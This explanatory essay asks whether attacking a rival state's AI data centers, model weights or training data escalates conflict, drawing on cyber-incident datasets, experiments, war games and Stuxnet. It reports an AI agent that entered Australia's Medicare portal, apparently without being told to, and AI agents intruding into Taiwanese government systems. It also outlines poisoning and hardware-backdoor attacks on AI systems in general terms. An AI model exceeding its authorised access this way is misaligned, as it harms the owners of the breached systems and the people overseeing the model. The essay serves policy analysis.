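# Attacking a rival's AI infrastructure and models: escalation or stability?

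## What counts as an attack on AI, and what escalation means

An attack on a rival's AI is one state's attempt to steal, corrupt, disable or destroy the data centers, models or training data that another state's AI depends on. Methods range from copying files to firing missiles. In 2026 Iran struck data centers in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. Governments increasingly treat AI as a source of military and economic strength, and strategists disagree about what will happen if they also treat it as a target. Some expect sabotage to restrain a dangerous competition with little harm to people, while others expect it to start or widen wars.

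Export controls on advanced chips pursue a similar goal through law. They involve neither intrusion nor force, so they are economic pressure rather than attacks, although the targeted state may not care much about the distinction.

### What a state's AI rests on

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, a calculation that occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips to run them can use the model. AI infrastructure means the chips and the data centers that house them, including the power supply, cooling and networks. The computing capacity it provides is called compute.

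*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) diagrams what national AI power requires: accelerators (the specialized chips), electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce. A state can build up each of these at home and degrade it abroad. A shortage of one input also limits the use of the others. A country can't run its accelerators without enough electricity and water, for example, so an attacker can hold back its AI without damaging any chips. The diagram is qualitative and does not estimate how far a particular attack would set a rival back.

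The physical inputs to AI are hard to hide. Project Rainier, an Indiana site that serves the AI developer Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts, according to estimates in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Such a site is a potential target for missiles, drones, and cyberattacks on its cooling or on a nearby power plant. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers could also plant backdoors in cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe a cruder method in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. More than 90 percent of public data centers rent space to several companies, and a technician with regular access could swap a component.

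Model weights are an attractive target for theft. IAPS notes that the most advanced ones embody hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labor, yet a thief can easily put them to use. Their size gives some protection, since nobody can memorize terabytes of data or easily move it out of a building unnoticed. But a rival may not need the weights, because distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, transfers some of a model's abilities without a break-in. Whether distillation amounts to theft is disputed.

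An attacker can poison training data by planting material that makes the resulting model behave wrongly. This may take little effort. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

Attackers can target a rival's AI staff directly or use them to reach its systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from the American research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and other organizations, lists coercion of AI personnel alongside weight theft, infrastructure sabotage and supply chain attacks. An engineer bribed or threatened by a foreign intelligence service can copy model weights or spoil a training run. A state that loses its engineers can train new ones only slowly and at high cost.

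### How the attacks differ

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges the options as a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. The higher rungs are, in ascending order, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and wider hostilities.

An older study gives reasons to distrust the ladder as a picture of escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, which RAND wrote for the US Air Force in 2008, pointed out that nobody can be sure which of two dissimilar acts an opponent will find worse. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, put weight theft and a spoiled training run on the same rung. Theft breaks nothing but cannot be undone, while the victim of a spoiled run can repeat it by spending more time and money. *Dangerous Thresholds* added that states sometimes escalate by accident, which the image of climbing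 a ladder leaves out.

It is more useful to ask four separate questions about each kind of attack. The answers below describe typical cases, and all have exceptions.

| Attack | Does the victim notice? | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Can the victim undo the damage? | Are people likely to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Often late, perhaps never | Often, but proving it in public is harder | No, because nobody can recall a copy | No |
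| Data poisoning | Perhaps only when the model misbehaves | Seldom | Yes, by cleaning the data and retraining | Only if the model controls something dangerous |
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps not, since it can pass for a fault | With difficulty | Mostly, by making repairs and repeating lost work | Unlikely |
| Open cyberattack | At once | Usually, though the attacker can deny it | Mostly, from backups and spare equipment | Unlikely, unless it cuts power that others share |
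| Physical strike | At once | Usually | Only by rebuilding, and never for the dead | Quite possibly |

Attacks on AI projects can easily go unnoticed. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years, according to IAPS. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would help hide many cyberattacks. The same unpredictability could lead a developer whose run fails for ordinary reasons to suspect an innocent rival. Secrecy also limits what an attacker can achieve, because sabotage that nobody recognizes can delay a project but cannot deter its owner from starting another.

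Attributing an attack involves both identifying the attacker and proving it publicly. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can generally trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but that publicly credible proof is much harder to get. So a government may know who attacked it and still be able to act as if it doesn't. A missile strike mostly removes that option. If the strike kills citizens, their government will also find it much harder not to respond, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers built in remote places.

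### Escalation, crisis stability and deterrence

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because each participant judges what is significant, two governments can honestly disagree about whether a conflict has escalated.

Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense by bringing in new weapons or new kinds of target, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation spreads a conflict to new places, as when Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing a rival's data center in a neutral country would do both.

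Intent matters too, and the study separates three cases:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy, and helped to bring the United States into the war.
- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as so serious. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia used cruise missiles against an air-defense site for purely practical reasons, and Serbian leaders took the new weapon for a major step up.
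- **Accidental escalation** is a mistake in execution, such as an aircrew bombing the wrong target.

Attacks on AI seem especially prone to causing inadvertent escalation, because hardly anyone has settled where the thresholds lie. The United States has not said how it would respond to the theft of model weights or the sabotage of a data center, and Gekker and colleagues believe this invites rivals to probe. *Dangerous Thresholds* suggests that better intelligence would only partly help, because in many cases an adversary does not form a view of an act until it occurs. It observed that American leaders themselves often could not know how they would respond to something like the destruction of their satellites.

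Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits the first full account of it to Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that the fear of being attacked can itself be a reason to attack. Soviet war plans of the 1960s show its absence, since they relied entirely on striking before the Americans did, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington also planned to strike first. Acton restricts the idea to nuclear weapons, but it also applies to other systems that frighten an enemy and are hard to defend. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls these tempting targets and gives American satellites as a possible example. A few huge data centers that an army relied on would fit the description rather well.

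Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the act will fail. For example, a developer that keeps tested copies of its weights at several sites gives a rival less reason to destroy any one copy. Punishment works poorly on an opponent that believes it has more at stake than the side making the threat.

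### Two opposed expectations

The case for sabotage as a restraint starts from the danger of the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that rushes to build it may lose control of the system, which threatens everyone. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Those rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and sabotage lets them do so without a war. Some cyberattacks leave few visible signs and could badly disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". A government that expects such attacks has less reason to gamble on a project of its own. On this view, sabotage can avert either outcome without killing anyone, and a ruined training run is a small loss by comparison.

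The opposing view is that the same stakes make states less cautious. If advanced AI really decides who dominates whom, leaders on either side may think their country's survival depends on it and take greater risks to protect it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that America's adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the United States ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage when no assault is imminent, would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

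Rendall and colleagues also argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not work, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. These doubts weaken the case for expecting restraint as much as the case for fearing war, since rivals would not be deterred by an attack that nobody would launch or that would not work.

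High stakes are therefore less decisive than either camp supposes, because they strengthen both the attacker's motive to strike and the victim's motive to hit back. Much depends on whether the victim sees a particular attack as a nuisance or a mortal threat, and it is unlikely to see a quiet theft the same way as a burning building.

The choice of comparison also matters, because sabotage could be more dangerous than a calm world and still be safer than the race it interrupts. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of war as high both in a world where states hold AI back by threatening sabotage and in one where the US government races for control of AI, and as middling in one where private companies carry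 on much as they do now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that escalation is a substantial drawback of deterrence by sabotage, but that an unrestrained race raises the danger too.

### Why the evidence is indirect

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of one nuclear-armed state crippling another's leading AI project. The closest case came in October, when Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers. But only Russia has nuclear weapons, and the two countries were already at war.

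The lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried to attack a rival's AI. Successful covert sabotage would look like a disappointing training run, and the victim might not know about it or might prefer not to disclose it. The cases that become public are a skewed sample, because they include only operations that failed to stay hidden and attacks that were never meant to be secret.

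That leaves related cases, none of which matches fully. Nuclear-armed states have hacked one another for decades, but they have seldom tried to destroy something the victim thought essential to its survival. Foreign governments sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, a roughly comparable strategic project, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strikes of 2026 hit data centers in the middle of wars, when the attackers had already decided to use force. Barnett and Scher still list it as an open research question whether sabotaging a rival's AI project would prompt further escalation.

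## What the record of state cyber operations shows about escalation

States have hacked one another for more than two decades without, as far as anyone knows, starting a war that way. This record is the best evidence that sabotage of a rival's AI could stay contained. Researchers have counted real incidents, asked people how they would respond to hypothetical ones, and traced particular rivalries year by year, and most of these studies find restraint. They agree less about why states hold back, and what restrains a government after its emails are stolen may not restrain it after an attack on something it considers vital.

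### What the incident counts show

Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Version 2.0, which they describe in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, each of which may include many separate intrusions. Espionage makes up 61 percent. Another 28 percent are disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails, and 10.7 percent are degradations, which damage or destroy part of the victim's systems. The team also scored each incident's severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). A few incidents scored five or six, and none scored higher.

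In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version of the dataset, covering 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, to study how victims responded. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim retaliated by cyber means within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Retaliation tended to match the severity of the original attack and rarely exceeded it. Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who had attacked repeatedly.

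These figures count only hacking in response to hacking as retaliation. A government that responded with sanctions or missiles is recorded as not having retaliated, so the figures can't show whether cyberattacks lead to the use of force. Looking at the wider history, Healey and Singh (2025) judge in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* that conflict has steadily intensified within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it.

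Whether to call that escalation depends on the definition. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) examined 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labeled 33 of them escalatory. Its rules consider a campaign's impact, its ties to a state, its link to a crisis and its persistence, and a campaign can satisfy them even if no one uses military force. Two people coded the cases separately and agreed on nearly every label, so careless coding does not explain the high number. Sources that use different definitions may report that most cyber campaigns escalate or that hardly any do, even when they describe the same events.

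### How much a record without war can prove

A record of cyber incidents without a war puts an upper bound on the risk that any one incident starts a war. Suppose every incident has the same chance *p* of starting a war, independently of the others. The chance that *n* incidents all pass without a war is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the true risk were higher, *n* incidents without a war would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

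With the 433 incidents in the dataset, the upper bound on the risk that an incident leads to war is 3/433, or 0.7 percent, which is about one war per 145 incidents. The dataset averages about 21 incidents a year, so a risk at the bound would bring a war about every seven years. Few people would put the true risk that high, but they would be relying on what they know about the incidents, because the count alone can't rule it out.

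Nor does the bound apply to a kind of attack that is absent from the sample. Splitting the dataset by type shows how quickly the reassurance fades:

| Kind of incident, 2000–2020 | Incidents without a war | 95 percent upper bound on the risk per incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | 433 | 0.7 percent |
| Espionage | About 264 | 1.1 percent |
| Degradation | About 46 | 6.3 percent |
| Severity seven or above | 0 | 100 percent |

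Stealing model weights is espionage, so the record covers it fairly well. Wrecking a training run would probably count as degradation, for which there is much less evidence. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's main data centers for months, or cut power to both the data centers and a city, might be more severe than anything in the sample. The data don't rule out any level of escalation risk for such an attack.

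A longer list of incidents would not fix this. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a broader European collection, has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. If none of them started a war, the bound on the chance that an incident does so drops to 0.09 percent, but thousands more minor incidents are no evidence about grave ones. The bound also assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful because China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States account for much of the activity and have had years to learn what the others will tolerate.

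Valeriano and Jensen assume that countless operations remain unknown. Those presumably also ended without war, since a war would be hard to miss. But if a victim never noticed an attack, its failure to retaliate is not evidence of restraint.

### How people respond to invented attacks

Experiments can test how people respond to kinds of attacks that have not happened. Jensen and Valeriano ran one with the polling company YouGov and reported it in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). About 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel read about a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers with a territorial dispute and a history of rivalry. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether respondents could choose cyber operations in reply. The respondents then advised one of the two states to de-escalate,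 respond in proportion, or escalate.

Only 9.9 percent of American participants, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis wanted to escalate. Whether the crisis had begun with a cyber incident made little difference. Cyber options seemed to replace some displays of force. Among Americans without cyber options, 110 chose a show of military force, compared with 66 in an equally large group that had them. Part of that drop may only reflect that people with more options choose each one less often. Jensen and Valeriano also report that Russians de-escalated more when they had cyber options, but the difference, 53 percent versus 49, is small enough to be due to chance.

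Among Russians who escalated when cyber options were available, the most common cyber choice was an attack on the rival's nuclear command system, which 24 selected. This number is too small to generalize to Russians as a whole. Still, even if average escalation is low, the government in an actual crisis could think like the minority who escalated.

In an experiment they summarize in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack by its consequences or its means. Almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The researchers varied how much harm it did and whether it was carried out by hackers, by aircraft or with a nuclear weapon. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent supported retaliatory airstrikes if hackers were responsible. Support was 55 percent after an attack by aircraft and 62 percent after a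 nuclear attack.

People seem to treat a cyberattack as less of a reason for war than an equally deadly bombing. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, may doubt that anyone can identify the culprit, or may feel less fear because the deaths come days later and there is no explosion to see. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how secrecy affects support for retaliation, calls the cause unclear and notes that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects. If people react less strongly only because nobody has lived through a deadly cyberattack, the first one could change that.

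The gap is also only 13 percentage points, and a leader who wanted to bomb the attacker would welcome 42 percent support. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally favor retaliation in kind, but became more willing to escalate as the hypothetical attack caused more deaths and greater financial losses. They also wanted harsher retaliation when a state agency or a terrorist group was behind the attack.

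Espionage provokes much less anger. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which spies entered American government networks through a software update, researchers asked 2,500 Americans how the United States should respond. More than 57 percent preferred a response without an attack, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. The theft of model weights would probably provoke a similar reaction.

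Citizens don't decide on war, so games played by officials may be a better guide. Between 2011 and 2016, the US Naval War College ran crisis games with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (Fischerkeller 2022) reports that in five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons. They held back because they thought hacking would escalate the crisis, possibly to nuclear war.

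Jensen and Valeriano cite the same games as a sign that officials are reluctant to escalate. Both readings are fair, but the players held back because they feared how the other side would react, and the games did not show that this fear was mistaken. A government that believes the reassuring research has less reason to be careful.

Schneider, who analyzed those games, said in an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) that uncertainty about cyberattacks confused players and slowed them down. This surprised her, because many scholars of international relations expect uncertainty to cause wars. She also found that giving players cyber weapons of their own often made them more confident. She now thinks the evidence points to deliberate escalation as the most likely path to war. By that reasoning, a state that believes it can switch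 off a rival's AI at the start of a conflict may be more willing to begin one.

### The United States and four rivals

Surveys and games leave out the history between real governments. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan examine that history in *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of their book on the subject. They trace US cyber conflicts with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They look especially for cases where escalation seemed most likely, so its absence is more informative than it would be in a random sample.

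The United States moved from diplomatic protests to criminal indictments and economic measures against China, and it has kept to that approach. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains of a hacking group that had operated for eight years and worked for a Chinese company. The company's clients included China's army and its Ministry of State Security, and the group's targets included NASA and the US Senate (Lee 2026, *Dark models*).

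The rivalry with Russia has involved election interference and intrusions into critical infrastructure. When Russian hackers got deep into Defense Department networks in 2008, the United States retaliated in cyberspace. In 2019 it emerged that the United States had placed malware in Russia's electrical grid, apparently as a warning. The Lonergans find little evidence in either rivalry that espionage campaigns cause escalation. The United States used cyber operations more readily against Iran and North Korea, which are weaker, but the Lonergans do not consider any of those operations escalatory.

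The North Korean case comes closest to sabotage of a rival's AI project. Under President Obama, the United States used cyber operations to try to spoil North Korean missile tests. The target was a nuclear-armed state's strategic weapons program, and no escalation followed. However, Valeriano and Jensen point out that the operations failed to stop the program. A government that is still making progress has less reason to retaliate, so the case can't show how North Korea would have reacted to sabotage that worked.

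All four rivalries also have the United States on one side. Its opponents had good reasons not to provoke the world's strongest military, so their restraint is weak evidence of how Washington would behave if a foreign attack threatened its own lead in AI. Smaller states have also held back, but they have considered stronger responses. After Iran carried out destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania weighed invoking NATO's mutual defense clause before settling on banning Iranian diplomats.

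### Why states have held back

The simplest explanation is that most cyberattacks do too little harm to justify a war. Erica Lonergan argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022) that hackers struggle to reach strategically important targets or achieve decisive results. She saw the small role of cyberattacks in the opening weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as further evidence. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 11 of the 272 operations they studied were followed by even a temporary concession, and the attackers in those cases had also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

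The effects of cyberattacks are also hard to predict, which makes leaders wary of ordering them. In 2017 an adviser reportedly urged President Trump to combine covert cyber operations with economic pressure on America's rivals. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Trump replied that "you and your cyber" were going to get him in a war.

This explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain an AI race through sabotage. An attack that does little damage is unlikely to start a war, but it is also unlikely to stop the rival's project. Stopping the project would take a more damaging attack, and the main reason for past restraint, that the attacks did little damage, would no longer apply.

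Serious attacks also take a long time to prepare. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) describes what the US military calls operational preparation of the environment, in which intruders enter the victim's network, learn how it works, secure their access, and build tools that fit that network and perhaps no other. The malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, for example, would have been useless against North Korea's. Iranian hackers spent months inside the oil company Saudi Aramco before they struck in 2012, and the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 relied on long reconnaissance of the power companies.

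A government usually can't answer a major cyberattack in kind within days unless it already has access to the right networks. The delay gives tempers time to cool. A government that does have access also has a reason not to wreck the network, because it could then no longer spy on it. But these obstacles apply only to retaliation by hacking, and a victim angry enough to use missiles could respond sooner.

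Secrecy also helps leaders avoid escalation. If the public hasn't heard of an intrusion, a government can absorb it or reply quietly without looking weak. But Healey and Singh point out that, because governments classify their own operations, an attack that looks unprovoked may be a proportionate reply to something only a few cleared officials know about. Secrecy would make it easier to overlook the theft of model weights or the unexplained failure of a training run, but not an attack on a data center whose customers notice within minutes that their services have stopped.

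Finally, states sometimes use cyber operations in place of force. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia answered with economic threats and with cyberattacks that overloaded Turkish websites. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment, and the United States hacked Iranian systems instead. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* describes such operations as a way to act while signaling a wish to avoid escalation.

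The 2019 episode is a popular example of a way out of a crisis, but by the following January the United States had killed a senior Iranian general and Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Nobody blames the cyber operations for these attacks. The operations gave the two governments time, which they did not use to settle their dispute.

It is doubtful that an attack on a rival's AI would work as a substitute in this sense, because it would have to replace a more violent act. If a government is about to bomb a rival's data center, hacking it instead reduces the danger. But if the two countries are at peace, hacking the data center to slow the rival's AI down starts a new confrontation.

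### Why a crisis may be different

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on how well two states are getting along. In the relatively calm decades after the Cold War, cyber operations relieved pressure by giving leaders nonlethal options. Healey and Jervis expect other mechanisms to take over when relations worsen, including ones they call "Spark" and "Pull Out the Big Guns".

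Fischerkeller objects more bluntly that states have no experience of cyber operations in a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. In such a crisis, as he defines it, the stakes are vital, leaders feel short of time, and war has become distinctly more likely. Nearly all the incidents in the datasets took place in day-to-day competition, which has none of these features. An accident that officials would normally sort out by telephone looks suspicious when both sides expect an attack.

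He warns that governments have few shared understandings about which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely. He also warns that an attack's effects may go further than planned. A complicated system can fail in ways the attacker did not foresee, malware can spread through connected networks, and damage to a local power supply can cascade into the wider grid. Large data centers are exposed to all these problems, since they are complex, draw huge amounts of power, and often house several companies' equipment.

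American military doctrine suggests that attacks with reversible effects carry a lower risk of retaliation. If so, much AI sabotage would carry a lower risk, because the victim could repair the damage. Fischerkeller calls the assumption dangerous because the doctrine does not address how it would hold up in a crisis. A victim may not know that the damage is reversible, or may not have time to repair it before needing the system.

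Buchanan and Cunningham warn that an intrusion can be dangerous before it does any damage, because preparing an attack looks very much like espionage. In both cases, the defender finds an intruder in its network studying how its systems work. An intruder can switch from spying to sabotage without any visible change, and there is some evidence that this happened before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. A government's promise that it is only spying doesn't help much, since a government preparing an attack would say the same.

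Suppose that an American and a Chinese military aircraft collide, and the two governments dispute who was at fault. Both have stepped up their network defenses, so they are more likely than usual to find intruders, who may have been there for years. Buchanan and Cunningham consider four reactions possible when leaders discover an intruder in an important military network. They might decide that an attack is imminent and strike first. If they were already inclined to fight, the discovery might be enough to persuade them. They might also dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but hold back because a war would be too damaging.

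To judge which is most likely, Buchanan and Cunningham studied official statements and military writings from both countries. US policymakers recognize that an adversary may mistake espionage for preparation to attack. Chinese writers recognize that an attack is hard to distinguish from preparation for one, but do not discuss the escalation that might result. The two governments had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham admit that someone could read the same evidence as showing no added risk, and conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed". The peaceful record can't refute this modest claim, because by 2020 the two countries had not had a military crisis since building up their cyber forces.

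Valeriano and Jensen, whose data did much to establish the case for restraint, share part of this worry. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of operating inside rivals' networks to stop attacks before they happen. The two researchers warned that such a policy would lead China and Russia to treat every intrusion as the beginning of an attack. In their view, the record of restraint reflects how states behaved from 2000 to 2016 and could change if states act differently.

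The same confusion would arise at an AI developer. An intruder who is copying model weights has much of the access needed to corrupt them or to ruin a training run. In peacetime, the company would remove the intruder and improve its security, and the government might indict someone. If the company found the intruder during a standoff over Taiwan, and the armed forces depended on its models, officials would have to consider whether they were about to lose those models.

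### Intrusions by AI agents

The datasets cover hacking that people planned and governments authorized. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, are changing how fast hacking happens and how much control people have over it.

Lee describes an attack in July 2026 that the Israeli security company Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned toward the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a culprit or report any disruption. The muted response fits the older pattern. Taiwan logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, and its officials spoke of such numbers without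 much alarm.

The speed of AI agents breaks with the older pattern. If they can do in days what used to take months, long preparation will no longer hold attackers back, and victims will be able to retaliate before their anger fades. Attacks are also becoming more frequent. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 observed Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to AI models. If the risk of war per incident stays the same, doubling the number of incidents roughly doubles the yearly risk. Healey and Singh note that AI could also make software more secure and help defenders spot attacks quickly, but they do not think anyone can predict with much confidence which effect will be larger.

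Agents can also break into foreign systems, apparently without being told to. In June 2026 an agent from the American AI developer OpenAI entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

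The Australian government responded with complaints and an investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic probe (*OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, Open Magazine, 2026). He also told the United Nations about the incident. Much of the anger was about the months OpenAI took to disclose the breach, which Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

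The response was mild for an intrusion into government systems, but the circumstances were very favorable. Australia is an American ally, the agent belonged to a private company, and the company eventually admitted what had happened. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset would exclude the case because no state initiated it. A single complaint from a government to a friendly company is weak evidence of how a rival would react.

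Between rivals in a crisis, an intrusion by a stray agent would look just like preparation for an attack. The agent's home government could say it was an accident, but so could a government that had ordered the intrusion. The home government might not know about the incident until the other side had begun to respond. Buchanan and Cunningham were concerned that a state could not credibly explain what its hackers were doing in a rival's network, and an agent's owners may not know what it was doing there themselves.

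## The sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent

Stuxnet stands out among the few recorded cyberattacks that destroyed equipment because its target was of great strategic importance to the victim. The malware, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran did not go to war over it, but killings, explosions, airstrikes and finally a war followed. The case therefore also shows how a campaign of sabotage can develop over nearly twenty years.

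### What Stuxnet achieved

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, while weapons use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Iran, which says its program is peaceful, built its main enrichment plant at Natanz.

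An early version of Stuxnet was apparently at work in Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. The malware closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, in one section of the plant, and took over the monitoring system so that the operators saw nothing unusual. The institute notes that this limited attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making anyone suspicious. A later version made centrifuges spin at harmful speeds.

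Security researchers discovered the malware in June 2010, so it may have gone unnoticed for two and a half years. It had also infected tens of thousands of computers in Iran, India, Indonesia and other countries, though it did little damage to them.

The main evidence of damage at Natanz is that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought this was more than ordinary wear would explain, even though Iran's centrifuges often broke. Iran admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges.

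The length of the delay to Iran's program is much less clear. According to press reports in 2012, Obama administration officials believed the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. A rough calculation gives only about six weeks. If output is proportional to the number of working centrifuges, and Iran needed a year to replace a ninth of them, it lost a ninth of a year's output. The true delay was probably longer, because this calculation leaves out any time when undamaged centrifuges stood idle while engineers looked for the fault.

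A follow-up study by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The study still considered the centrifuge losses serious because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of that type. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine breakage, so losing another 1,000 used up a good part of what remained.

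Barzashka (2013) is more skeptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, where she calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasons that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while other governments worried less about the program because they believed it had suffered a major setback.

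Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to a Cato Institute article. This growth rules out a lasting setback but not a temporary one, because the stock might have grown faster without the sabotage. A delay of some months seems more likely than a two-year delay or none. Serious estimates still vary widely, even though international inspectors were visiting the plant and counting the centrifuges.

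### Iran's response

Iran repaired the damage, continued enriching uranium and built up its own hacking forces. In August 2012, malware erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco. Over the following months, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. US officials attributed both attacks to Iran, which denied involvement.

Iran had grievances besides Stuxnet, though many accounts treat these attacks as revenge for it. Malware had wiped computers in Iran's oil industry that April, and Western sanctions were cutting off its banks and oil exports. The targets, an oil company and banks, fit those grievances better than they fit revenge for an attack on centrifuges.

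Iran made no military reply to Stuxnet, and it had several reasons not to. It was much weaker than the suspected attackers. By the time it knew the cause, it had already replaced the broken centrifuges, and the program was growing again. A missile attack would have risked the whole program to avenge a fairly small loss.

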